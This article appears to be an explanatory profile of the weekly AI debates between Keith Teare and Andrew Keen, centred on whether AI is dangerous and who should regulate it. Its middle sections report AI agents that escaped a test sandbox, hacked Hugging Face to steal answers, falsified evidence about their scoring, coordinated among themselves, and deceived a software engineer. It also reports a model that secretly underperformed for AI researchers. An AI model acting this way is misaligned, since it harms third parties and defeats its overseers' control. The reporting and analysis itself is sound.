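# Keith Teare and Andrew Keen's weekly debates on AI and its risks

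## Who Teare and Keen are, and how the weekly conversation works

Keith Teare and Andrew Keen are British-born entrepreneurs and writers who have long lived in Northern California. They record a weekly conversation in which they argue about that week's technology news. Teare publishes a weekly newsletter, *That Was The Week*, and Keen hosts an interview podcast, *Keen On America*, formerly called *Keen On*. The conversations appear on Keen's podcast under the newsletter's title. Since 2023, much of their discussion has been about AI. Teare is usually the optimist and Keen the sceptic.

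### Keith Teare

Teare (born 1954 in Scarborough, Yorkshire) has been starting technology companies since the early 1980s. He helped start Cyberia, a London cafe that began renting out internet access in 1994, and Easynet, an early internet provider for households. In *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, from late July 2026, Keen retold the story that when the cafe opened, the BBC only wanted to ask Teare about online porn. Teare still cites this as an early example of people's fear of new technology.

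His next company, RealNames, let people type a plain name into a browser instead of a web address. 20VC's *Co-Founding TechCrunch and The Benefits of Not Raising Venture Funding* (2015) reports that it raised more than £130 million in venture funding and had an implied value of £1.5 billion when it filed to go public. RealNames closed in 2002 and blamed Microsoft. Teare later ran Archimedes Labs, a start-up incubator in Palo Alto, and Accelerated Digital Ventures, a British investment company. He is now founder and chief executive of SignalRank, a venture firm built around an index of leading private companies.

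So Teare has money in the industry he defends. The notes to episode 1856 of Keen On list several start-ups that Archimedes had backed, including one that Miro bought and another that Dolby bought. Teare also builds with the tools he talks about. In February 2025 he told Keen that he had spent most of the week making a system of AI agents for SignalRank. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, but when he predicts large returns from AI, he is talking about his own line of business.

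Teare's role in TechCrunch, the technology news site that Michael Arrington started in 2005, is disputed. The podcast 20VC billed him as its co-founder in 2015, but that was the podcast's wording, not Teare's, so it doesn't settle the matter. Arrington objected on his blog, Uncrunched, in February 2018. He wrote that he had agreed to list Teare as an "editor", though Teare never wrote anything for the site, and had then been too busy to protest when Teare appeared at conferences as a founder. The Hustle's *Will the real TechCrunch founder please stand up?* reported Teare's reply that week. He said that he had never claimed credit, that he and Arrington were partners in a company named Archimedes Ventures at the time, and that he had been "very supportive". Early notes from Keen On America claim only that Archimedes was TechCrunch's "original incubator".

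Teare was a political activist before he went into business. He took part in anti-racist campaigns in Britain from 1979, and in 1988 Penguin published his book *Under Siege*, about racism and violence in the country. He wrote it under the name "Keith Tompson" because far-right groups were targeting activists. His doctorate was on why capitalism is never static. Keen likes to remind him of this past, and once opened a show by saying he had nearly introduced Teare as Marx.

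### Andrew Keen

Keen (born around 1960 in Hampstead, London) studied history in London and political science at Berkeley. In 1995 he founded Audiocafe.com, a Silicon Valley company, with money from Intel and SAP, and he became a critic of Silicon Valley after it folded in April 2000. In 2006 he attacked "Web 2.0", then the name for websites that rely on their users' contributions, as a utopian movement that resembled Marx's communist society. In his book *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), he defended experts and professionals against free amateur content. He warned that if people kept giving content away or stealing it, there might be no professional music, newspaper or publishing business left in 25 years. Tim O'Reilly, the publisher who had popularised the term Web 2.0, thought Keen was just looking for an angle to sell a book.

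In *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015), Keen turned from culture to economics. He argued that the internet had promised openness but produced monopolies on the scale of Apple and Amazon. In the milder *How to Fix the Future* (2018), he looks for remedies in regulation, competitive innovation, social responsibility, education, and the choices of workers and consumers. Readers who know Keen only as Teare's opponent could mistake him for a critic with no solutions to offer.

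Keen also has a tie to the industry. Early notes for Keen On America listed his wife as Google's vice-president of litigation and discovery.

Keen set out his view of AI in March 2016, seven years before the conversations covered here, at a public debate in New York organised by Intelligence Squared U.S., now called Open to Debate. He and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued for the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence" against the sociologist James Hughes and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. According to Open to Debate's transcript, Keen said that he and Lanier were "not against the technology in itself". He distrusted the ideology around it, the belief that AI would free people from work, illness and even death. He said that Marx had expected the same sort of liberation from the industrial revolution and had been entirely wrong, and that the internet had produced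 new elites instead of the equality its prophets promised. He asked who would own the AI platforms, and whether anyone trusted Google, Facebook and Amazon to run them for mankind's benefit.

Hughes, who spoke next, said the solution was political: people would have to tax the rich and create a safety net themselves, because AI would not do it for them. He said that treating AI as either the cure or the cause of social ills distracted from that work. Keen was not persuaded, and in his closing statement he called it "utterly absurd" to expect any government to find the money and the political will to support people who don't work.

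Between the opening and closing statements, the moderator, John Donvan, asked about machines turning on humanity and quoted Elon Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Keen called it absurd to think that robots would become conscious within five or ten years. He granted that it was "not impossible", but found the subject too speculative to be healthy for the debate. He thought the real issues were jobs and ownership. Keen's view of catastrophe in 2016 was therefore closer to Teare's than their later billing as optimist and sceptic suggests.

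The audience voted before and after the debate. Support for the motion rose from 30 to 59 percent and opposition fell from 41 to 30 percent, so Keen's side won. The result measures how persuasive one New York audience found two good speakers on one evening. Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, written the next day, noted that Keen and Lanier had stressed that their target was "the promise" and not AI itself.

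### The weekly conversation

The earliest Keen On America notes for the joint show are undated. One set is for a talk about Silicon Valley's hopes of a "tech rebirth around generative AI", which fits the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Another is for a talk in which Teare would explain why AI was "now unstoppable". By episode 1856 Keen On was calling the conversation "our weekly KEEN ON wrap of tech news", and it has remained broadly weekly, usually on a Saturday. It is a small part of Keen's output, which is about an episode a day. He published episode 2984, with Teare, in late July 2026 and had reached episode 3078 by 26 October (Keen, 2026, *A History of Cities in 32 Inventions*).

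Travel has changed the format more than once. In May 2026, when Keen was in Korea, the two men invited a guest, Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, instead of holding what Keen called the "traditional one-on-one". The following month Keen was in Europe, and Teare went ahead without him in a way discussed below.

In an ordinary week Teare writes an editorial and chooses the articles, and Keen asks the questions. The episode of 15 February 2025 is a fair example, and Keen On America (2025) published a long transcript of it. Teare's editorial had called a speech by the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, at the AI summit in Paris "a breath of fresh air". Keen began with that and then worked through the rest of the newsletter: an investor's essay on which jobs AI would take, reports on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a start-up of the week, a post of the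 week and Keen's interview of the week.

Keen looks for weak points in Teare's arguments. When they discussed Vance's speech, he asked why an America First politician would want strong AI companies in Europe. Teare replied that Vance didn't want that. He wanted a market for American firms, and had given "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech". Keen later read out a criticism by the investor Albert Wenger, who had found the speech jingoistic, and assumed that Teare would reject it, but Teare said, "I do agree with him." By the end of the conversation, Teare's position was much more qualified than the headline of his editorial.

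Teare's view can also change within a week. According to Keen On's *No AI Good Guys?*, from 2026, Teare had argued one Saturday that Anthropic was wrong to resist the US government's use of AI in warfare. His next editorial was titled "No Good Guys", and he now described two of the protagonists as "naughty boys in the playground". So the date of anything Teare says matters about as much as the wording.

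Keen writes the introduction that goes out with the recording, so he gets the last word, and he uses it to comment on Teare's views. In 2025 Keen On America introduced Teare as a "techno-determinist" for whom the boom in AI investment "can't possibly go wrong". In the notes from Keen On America, Keen responded "I'm not so sure" to an editorial that took seriously the idea of an organised campaign to spread fear of AI. Before the Rauch episode, Keen wrote in *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?* that Teare was "just about the only person in the universe" who thinks AI is benign. These are jokes between friends, but they are also one debater's account of the other, and they make Teare's views seem simpler than they are in the conversations.

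### How far the record can be trusted

Some episodes have a full transcript. For many others, the only written record is the show notes, which consist of the published introduction and, especially in 2025, a list of takeaways. The earliest notes contain only one sentence and two biographies.

Even the transcripts contain errors. The one from February 2025 has "DeepSea" for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and "Single Rank" for Teare's own firm, which are easy to correct. Other errors could mislead readers. A remark about intelligent roads appears under Keen's name, though it sounds like Teare's answer. Teare also appears to say that OpenAI would fold a model named "Q*" into GPT-5. The transcription software probably misheard him, because OpenAI had announced that week that it would do this with a model named o3. The takeaways at the top of the page repeat the error as a fact about OpenAI.

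The takeaways for that episode have a second fault: they omit the concessions, which are the most interesting part of a debate. They cover the topics accurately enough, and record Vance's speech as a possible turning point in relations between the US and Europe. But they leave out Teare's agreement with Wenger and his remark that American confidence on AI was "coming from a place of weakness".

Keen may not have written the list. In the same conversation he said he was using AI "more and more to summarize these conversations" and did not need a large editorial staff. The notes that Keen On America published around the end of March 2025 include a summary of the week's conversation by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Keen thought a 12-year-old could have written it. He then asked Claude for five takeaways and liked those much better, though the first repeats the opening of the summary almost word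 for word. Other episodes from that year, such as one on whether AI would kill Apple, have unattributed takeaways. It is safest to treat every takeaway as a summary, which is good evidence of what the two men discussed but poor evidence of how either of them put it.

Keen's own writing has a different weakness: he tends to favor the better story. In July 2026, for example, he credited Teare with the world's first internet cafe, though the cafe, Cyberia, is usually described as Britain's first.

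Keen did not take part in one episode in June 2026. A week later, in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, he explained that Teare had run the show alone with a "chillingly authentic" Andrew Keen bot, an AI imitation that Keen found more interesting than the original. The bot's lines are not evidence of Keen's views. Teare's lines are his own, but the real Keen was not there to object to them.

Teare wrote his book *Who Owns Intelligence* with AI in under a week in July 2026, and Keen quotes him calling it "a realization of my individual self, not an alienation of it". AI drafted at least some of the words, but Teare has put his name to them and defends them, so it is fair to hold him to the book's argument.

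### Where each man starts

In February 2025 Keen asked Teare how a man with a background in "left-wing communist activism" could agree with Vance, and with Musk the week before. Teare answered that he no longer liked the labels, which forced a modern story into "an old set of boxes". He reasoned that innovation raises economic output and that output goes with social good, so anyone who wants people to live well has to back growth. Keen objected that by this test everyone is a progressive, and Teare replied that not many could deliver the growth. His case for growth leads easily to the positions he defends every week: that AI is not dangerous in itself, that governments are badly placed to manage it, and that it can bring abundance, by which he means basic goods and services cheap enough for all.

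Keen starts from the promises made about AI, which he has heard before about the internet. He asks the same questions about AI that he asked in 2016: who will own it, and what will everyone else do for a living? By 2025 he was using AI to summarise the show, and in its notes he counted himself among the "traditional tech naysayers".

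## Is AI itself dangerous?

Teare argues that AI is not dangerous. He said so most bluntly in episode 2877 (18 April 2026), titled *Let's Just Say It Out Loud: AI Is Not Dangerous*. Keen wrote in his introduction, *Just Say It Out Loud* (Keen On), that he was "certainly not so sure" and told listeners to take their "ideological medicine", but he offered little argument. Jonathan Rauch of Brookings questioned Teare's view most closely in May, in episode 2910, when he raised five worries about AI and asked Teare to answer them.

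### What Teare claims

Teare claims that a language model is a statistical engine over words, that it has no awareness or plan, that it can do only what people permit, and that the danger lies in what people do with it. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

As Keen reports it, Teare called AI a "word-counting machine" in the conversation with Rauch. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, trains on words alone and turns them into a graph of probabilities that shows how close one word is to another. It then answers questions word by word. In that sense, Teare said, it is no cleverer than a calculator. He had made the same comparison a few weeks before episode 2877, in Keen On's *We Shape Our AI, Thereafter It Shapes Us*, where he described AI as a "calculating machine" that someone has to prompt and that starts from scratch in each session.

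This is a fair description of how a model writes a sentence, but "counting" understates what the model does. A model is a neural network with billions of adjustable values, and developers train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks. They also build agents, which are models with access to tools such as a browser or a command line. Unlike a calculator, an agent can work for hours or days after a single request.

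Teare concludes from this picture that the idea of AI having awareness, consciousness or a plan is "mythological". He told Rauch that AI sits in a prison and humans decide what the doors are, so it can send email only if people give it access to email.

Teare therefore sees people as the source of danger. He says what matters is "what a human does with AI, not what the AI does itself". He had been just as wary of people in Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring*, published on 10 May 2026: "You can't be confident about human decision-making."

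The April notes contradict this. According to one of the takeaways on Keen On America, Teare claims that AI is not dangerous at all, "not in the wrong hands". But if the danger lies in what people do with AI, then AI is dangerous in the wrong hands. The April phrase comes from an unattributed summary, so Teare may have put it more carefully, while the May version is a direct quotation. The May version is also much easier to defend, because the April one conflicts with a point the security expert Bruce Schneier makes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. He explains that a model that finds loopholes on its own is very useful to someone with a real problem to solve, and "equally dangerous" when the user wants to do harm.

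The claim that people are the danger also doesn't lead to optimism by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, Malik (2023) starts from the same premise, that AI does not cause harm on its own, and concludes that everyone should worry about the people who control it. The futurist Jamie Metzl, who appeared on Keen's show a few days after episode 2877, called these technologies "morally agnostic". He wanted national regulation because he thought hoping that AI executives would do the right thing was a terrible strategy. Teare concludes from the premise that AI is "not dangerous" only by treating "the AI" and "people using AI" as separate subjects. That distinction is fine for assigning blame, but it doesn't help estimate how much harm to expect.

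### Rauch's five worries

Rauch worried about disruption of the labour market, political upheaval, damage to mental health and cognition, malicious actors, and an AI that becomes conscious, sets its own agenda and kills everyone. Keen, who hosted the conversation and wrote it up, added no objections of his own in his notes.

Only the last worry is about AI acting by itself. The other four are about what happens to people, or what people do, once AI is everywhere. Teare's account of how a model works doesn't make any of those four less likely, and he accepts some of them outright. According to Keen, Rauch worried most that humans would handle AI irresponsibly, and Teare agreed. Both men also expected serious short-term job losses.

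Teare's likely answer on mental health appears in *We Shape Our AI*, where he objected to a court verdict against Meta. He said the verdict depicted humans as infants because it treated a depressed girl as a passive victim of media with no part in her own decisions. This is again an argument about responsibility, and a girl can make her own decisions and still be harmed by a product. Doctors and statisticians would have to determine whether a chatbot harms its users.

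The best exchange was about consciousness. Teare had argued that a machine that only correlates words can't have awareness or an agenda. Rauch replied that the brain is also made of "dumb neurons", yet something emerges from them. He meant emergence in the ordinary philosophical sense, in which a whole can have properties that none of its parts has, just as a person can understand English although no single neuron does.

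Rauch's reply shows that Teare needs a further argument to get from simple parts to a simple whole, though it doesn't show that any language model is aware. Teare didn't offer that argument. He answered that what AI can do is "constrained by what humans allow it to do" and that the agency is human, which changed the question from what a model is to what people let it do. That was sensible, because even an AI with an agenda is harmless if the limits people set on it hold. But his case then depends almost entirely on those limits.

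### Doubt as a business

Teare argues that AI is harmless and that so many people, including some who build it, say otherwise because fear is profitable.

In April Teare aimed this at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Keen On's *Let's Just Say It Out Loud* sets out his reading that Amodei is pitching his own company when he warns that AI might kill everyone or put everyone out of work. On this reading, the pitch is that AI is too dangerous to trust to anyone else, so the government should back Anthropic and not supervise it. Teare preferred Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who acknowledges the risk and then explains what he is doing about it. It is odd for Teare to praise Hassabis for addressing the risk when he holds that AI isn't even potentially dangerous.

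He also blamed the media, and said the public was already receptive. Citing Stanford's AI Index, he noted that Americans trust AI less than people in any other country do. He attributed this to economic pessimism, which he considered justified, and thought the Chinese trusted AI more because their economy had given them reasons for hope.

He made the argument more general with Rauch. Whenever a major technology has uncertain effects, he said, someone builds a business on the doubt, as happened with nuclear power and climate change. He conceded that the fears wouldn't sell if they weren't reasonable, but complained that the business makes real possibilities seem more likely than they are.

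An earlier episode took the suspicion further. Its notes are undated but call Ilya Sutskever OpenAI's former chief scientist, so it came out after he left the company in 2024. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt had described an orchestrated "panic campaign" about the inevitability of an AI apocalypse, driven by people such as Sutskever, and Teare devoted that week's newsletter to her thesis. Keen doubted it, and said that Silicon Valley is fond of conspiracy theories, particularly against itself. After Weiss-Blatt joined the conversation, he conceded only that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd". He didn't say that the campaign existed or that its warnings were false.

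A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Amodei's financial interest is a good reason to give his word less weight, and anyone who believes in AI risk only because he says so should think again. But the risk itself still has to be judged on the evidence. Teare's own example of climate change works against him, because plenty of people have made money from concern about warming and the planet has warmed anyway. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, Teare's stake in the industry would also refute his.

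Teare's view of Amodei also shifts. In early 2026, discussing Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with Keen, he compared Amodei to a religious teenager who wants sex now and feels guilty about it. Keen, the sceptic of the two, shared this distrust, and Keen On America records his verdict as "Teare is right". In March the title of episode 2835 suggested that Amodei might be the century's first real leader. The episode notes on Keen On America credit Teare with the "best point of the week", that fear thrives because nobody is leading on AI, and add that Amodei was at least trying to fill the gap. The charge that he was only pitching came a month later. By June Teare was complaining that the AI companies had "invited the government into the room" and that, as Keen quotes him, the government now behaved as if it owned the door. If Amodei wanted the government's backing without its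 control, his plan had gone badly.

### The Hugging Face breach

An actual case relevant to the argument about doors arose in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that it had detected an intrusion into its systems "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Days later OpenAI said the agents were its own.

According to Willison (2026), OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with its guardrails off when the model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Washington Week reports that the attack took place on 11 July and involved 700 agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack.

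The breach bears most directly on Teare's claim that AI can do only what people permit. If "permit" means that people have left some route open, the claim is true but trivial, because no software can use a connection that doesn't exist. If it means that people have agreed to what the software does, which is the sense that matters for safety, the breach contradicts the claim. Hugging Face had not agreed to any of it, and PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) reports that the agents acted "without being told to do so".

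Teare's defenders can fairly point to the human errors. TechCrunch, quoted in *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, reported that OpenAI had "failed to properly configure" an environment that should have had no link to the internet. OpenAI had also chosen to switch the guardrails off. In *Fragments*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) compares the episode to a virus escaping from a laboratory and holds the model builders morally responsible. The comparison supports Teare's view that people were at fault, but it counts against his view that AI itself isn't dangerous, because a virus that escapes through human error can still do harm.

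The agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's systems bears on the claim that AI has no plan. *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that within days the agents had organised a sprawling project to reverse-engineer the program scoring them and falsify evidence. Some even sacrificed themselves for the "collective". Clark also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who found that the agents were often interested in helping their "peers" when this did nothing for their own task. The agents coordinated on message boards they had set up themselves. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) excerpts an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, remarked that in hundreds of thousands of messages no agent asked a human whether any of this was all right.

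None of this proves that the agents were aware, and Teare could answer that their messages were only more words. He would find it harder to deny that they had a plan. If a plan is a series of steps towards a goal, adjusted along the way, the agents had one whether or not they were aware. His point that each session starts from scratch doesn't help his case much either, once agents can leave notes for one another.

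The computer scientist Cal Newport shows that one can accept nearly everything Teare says about language models and still reject his conclusion. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport denies that agents are devious or have agendas of their own, but he thinks letting them carry out their own plans is a really bad idea because a language model's output is unpredictable. He compares it to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog in the hope that it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, nobody needs a theory of the dog's intentions. This seems the right answer to Teare's argument from "no awareness", since Hugging Face would have had the same problem whether or not the AI was aware.

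Teare responded the same week that OpenAI admitted what had happened. In the notes to episode 2984, from late July, Keen reports Teare's view that the company "caught, stopped, and reported it faster than any regulator could".

The evidence that the models were "caught" is mixed. *OpenAI's Lab Leak* relays an account in which OpenAI's security team discovered the activity. But Hugging Face, the victim, went public first, and Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates its detection of the attack to around 13 or 14 July. Politico's *OpenAI's rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days and staged a second attack* (2026) then reported that the models had been loose for more than four days, and that a second AI company had confirmed they also targeted one of its customers. That delay is weak evidence that self-policing works quickly.

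The claim that the incident was "reported" is better supported. OpenAI did identify its own models, and it later gave two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, six days to study the incident. They published a 91-page report on 26 August. As Platformer notes, OpenAI did not have to make so much public. Teare may be right that a regulator would have been slower, but the July incident can't show this because no American regulator was watching OpenAI's internal tests.

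After the breach involving OpenAI, Anthropic checked its own records and disclosed three incidents in which its models had hacked into another company during internal tests, according to CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*. Several incidents at two companies are harder to attribute to bad luck than one misconfigured environment would be, and they suggest that laboratories often don't know which outside systems their models can reach during tests.

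### The British test

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two agents it was evaluating in July had targeted real people and organisations in what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action". One agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* describes the Mythos agent's case as the more serious. That agent created fake online identities, tried to deceive a software engineer and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute says that no harm resulted.

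This case tests Teare's claim about permission differently, because the institute deliberately ran the agent with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Its staff had chosen what the agent could reach, as Teare says people do, but that choice didn't determine what the agent would do with the access. The agent used it against a stranger whom nobody had asked it to attack.

The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) quotes the agent's written reasoning, where it wrote that "the consequences are genuine". The agent carried on anyway. When the project's maintainer caught it, it tried to win the maintainer over, and it also set out to trick another AI agent. Going ahead after noting the consequences fits Teare's picture of an engine without understanding quite well, but it is also a reason to trust the engine less. The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave instead saw "rudimentary tradecraft,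 unambiguous deceptive intent, improving". If he is right about the intent, the case also counts against Teare's claim that AI has no plan.

Both July incidents came from tests with safeguards off, so they can't show how often a model in ordinary use would behave this way. But Teare claimed that such behavior could not happen without permission, and a few clear cases are enough to refute that.

### "No speedometer"

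In Keen's *Shut Up or Shut Down?*, published on 13 September 2026, Teare repeated that "AI is not dangerous, period" and that AI does not exist as an independent actor. The day before, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown. Teare thought this showed how weak the industry's leaders were, and suspected they wanted to hold back open-source competitors. He judged them either naive or manipulative, and thought Amodei, with a $2 trillion stock market listing ahead, was playing "a high-stakes game".

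Keen had come across the phrase "independent actor" on the show before. During the 2024 US election campaign, he and Teare fed Teare's editorial to NotebookLM, a Google tool that summarises documents. Its output described AI as "becoming an independent actor", and Keen wrote on Keen On America that much of the week's tech news bore this out. The phrase came from the software, so it isn't evidence that Teare has changed his mind. Keen's comment shows that he was taking the idea seriously two years before the July breach.

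Teare also came closest to a concession in the September episode, when he discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. "The minute there is recursive self-learning, there's no speedometer," he said. "It's either on or off." He argued that anyone who believes that humans can't control this process, and that it will produce malicious agents, should, to be consistent, want to shut AI down and not merely slow it. He doesn't believe this himself, but in making the argument he allows that AI could be dangerous under certain conditions, which is more than he allowed in April. The dispute is then about whether those conditions will arise.

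Teare thinks AI won't threaten humanity. He argued that it would need biological or nuclear weapons to do so, and called that chain of events "fantastical". Keen replied that hijacking planes and flying them into the World Trade Center had been fantastical too. Teare answered that "9/11 is one airplane", though the hijackers took four. Keen had the better argument, because events that sound absurd can still happen. An AI had broken out of a test to steal the answers, which would have sounded absurd not long before. Ten years earlier, Keen had called the subject too speculative for a healthy debate, but now he was telling Teare not to rule out the danger.

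## Who should make the rules for AI?

If AI can do only what people permit, as Teare maintains, somebody has to decide what to permit. Teare has never wanted the government to make that decision. Until 2026 he mostly argued against other people's plans, such as a pause in development and the European Union's regulations. In June 2026 he proposed an institution of his own, and Keen objected that it was technocracy.

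### A pause and a tide

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. According to Keen's notes to episode 1405 of Keen On America, from the same year, Teare thought a pause was "absurd", though he may have put it less strongly himself. The notes also refer hopefully to a future in which nobody would have to work.

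In episode 1478, in May 2023, Teare compared regulators to King Canute, who in the popular story ordered the tide to stop. But AI's development depends on a handful of companies, which decide what models to train and how much to spend on chips, and could decide differently. The comparison also fits badly with Teare's argument that AI is harmless because humans have all the agency, since it leaves them almost none.

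The same month, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for a new agency to license the most powerful models. Teare would see that request differently three years later, but at the time he expected governments to matter less and less. Keen On America's notes to an episode from about March 2024 describe his faith in an "inevitably progressive arc of history away from the power of government". That week, Congress had moved against TikTok and the EU against Apple.

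### Vance in Paris

J.D. Vance told the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. When Teare and Keen discussed the speech four days later, Teare said it contained little new for Americans, but he admired it because Vance delivered it to European regulators in person and "rubbed their noses in it". He said Europeans were still mainly discussing how dangerous AI was, and that most American AI products never launched in Europe because of the many layers of regulation.

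Keen exposed the weakness in this argument when he asked why an America First politician would want a strong Europe. Teare answered that Vance didn't think any European company could compete in an open market. But if European companies would lose even without the rules, the rules can't be the main thing holding them back. Europeans would still get the products sooner, but that is a smaller benefit than the economic revival that Teare's praise suggested.

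Although he recommended the American outlook to Europe, he also thought America was declining economically relative to China. "America is the next Europe. China is the next America," he said, and he pointed to the tariffs as evidence.

Keen then questioned whether the speech reflected a change of mood. Teare had described a new zeitgeist in which "tech is good, AI is good, censorship is bad", but Keen replied that people in Palo Alto, where Teare was speaking from, had always thought this, and that universities and book publishers thought the opposite. Teare answered that he watched the liberal channel MSNBC every morning, and that Trump would win by a larger margin if an election were held that day. Neither of these points is about AI, and the Stanford figures Teare cited a year later, which show how little Americans trust the technology, support Keen's view.

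The two men also discussed what had changed in Europe that week. In the takeaways published with the episode, Keen On America credited the speech with prompting regulators to pull back. Teare was more careful in the conversation: "I wouldn't give too much credit just to the speech."

The dates support him on the EU. In its 2025 work programme, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. It adopted the programme on the day Vance spoke but had obviously drafted it earlier. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the directive's text. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, stayed in force.

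Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech. American influence is more plausible here, but the institute kept testing models, and it ran the July 2026 test in which an agent attacked a stranger's software project.

In the episode, Keen confused regulatory capture with heavy regulation, which matters for what came later. Regulatory capture means that established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The investor Albert Wenger had praised Vance only for resisting it. Keen applied the term to Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who was best known for taking the largest companies to court. Teare did not correct him and went on to complain about Senator Elizabeth Warren.

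He ended by complaining that "the main threat to democracy is unelected bureaucrats blocking progress." His example was Barack Obama's health reform, which Washington had forced Obama to water down. The example is poor because the people who watered it down were mostly elected members of Congress. His principle was that voters choose leaders, and unelected officials shouldn't stop those leaders from doing what they promised.

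### An ICANN for AI

Sixteen months later, in the episode of 6 June 2026, Teare contrasted "successful capitalism" with "unsuccessful government" and suggested that an unelected institute modelled on ICANN should oversee AI.

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit founded in California in 1998. It coordinates the root of the domain name system, the master list of endings such as .com and .uk that lets every computer find the same site at the same address. Working groups draft its policies on generic endings such as .com. Their members include companies that run and sell domain names, other businesses, and non-commercial users. The groups look for consensus before a council representing these interests votes. If a large enough majority of the council approves a policy, the board has to adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors vote against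 it. Governments advise the board through a committee, but the board can reject their advice.

It is easy to see why ICANN appeals to Teare, whose company RealNames once sold an alternative to web addresses. ICANN is international and technically competent, no government runs it, and the internet has grown enormously under it. A similar institute for AI could bring together people who understand the models and spare companies from satisfying every country separately.

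The comparison with ICANN is weak because the institute would lack ICANN's power to enforce its policies. Nearly everyone uses the same root, and a company that wants to run a domain ending in it has to sign ICANN's contract. AI has no equivalent, so a laboratory that disliked the institute's decision could keep training and selling its model. Companies also benefit from ICANN's coordination, since an address that led to different sites on different computers would be useless, but a laboratory may gain by ignoring a safety limit that its rivals obey.

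ICANN's job is also much narrower. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate internet services or the content they carry, while an AI institute would have to judge AI products themselves. ICANN isn't quick either, and slowness is one of Teare's main complaints about governments. Its community began work on a policy for new domain endings in late 2005, but ICANN didn't open applications until January 2012.

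Teare's institute would therefore need someone to make companies obey, most obviously the state. ICANN itself worked under contract to the US Commerce Department for its first 18 years, until 2016. Teare could avoid the problem by making his institute purely advisory, but then it could not stop a company that ignored it. If he gives it legal force, he needs the governments he calls unsuccessful to pass the law and enforce it.

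Keen objected that the plan amounted to technocracy, or government by experts, and said the situation called for new political parties. He was fairly using Teare's own principle from the Vance episode against him, but his argument is less useful as a remedy. A new party in the United States would need years to win anything, and once in office it would still need someone who could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In 2016, Keen had said it was absurd to expect governments to support people without work. He seems to have kept his low opinion of existing politics and concluded that it needs replacing.

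Later in June, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball suggested a way to divide the question between them in his Hyperdimensional essay *Leviathan Waking*. He draws on the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who separates what the public should decide, such as how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, from the technical work of carrying out those decisions. Both of his examples concern Fable, a model Anthropic released that month. Anthropic had made Fable secretly give worse answers to people doing advanced AI research, and dropped the practice after protests. People could see that this was unfair without an audit. But judging how serious a particular jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) is takes expertise that politicians don't have.

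If decisions are divided this way, Keen is right about the first kind and Teare about the second. Under Hadfield's scheme, competing private bodies do the technical work, which ought to appeal to Teare. But public authorities are in charge of those bodies, and Teare has not explained how his institute would manage without such authorities.

### The government takes a model offline

On 2 June 2026, four days before Teare made his proposal, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary 30-day programme for testing frontier models, the most capable ones, before their release. Hyperdimensional quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorised mandatory licensing. The notes to the 6 June episode wrongly describe the order as requiring the tests.

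Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got around Fable's guardrails and exposed the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and its more powerful relative, Mythos. When Anthropic did not comply, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

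Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone, saying it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later in June.

By the end of the month, Keen reported a wider restriction in his notes to episode 2955. He wrote that the Commerce Department had told both OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed its approval for each customer who bought their frontier models. He added that this was "supposedly" voluntary, for now.

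Teare blamed the companies, writing in his editorial, "Payback's a bitch, baby!" He argued that Amodei and Altman had spent more than a year raising false alarms about their own technology because they wanted government involvement as a barrier against competitors, and that they now had it.

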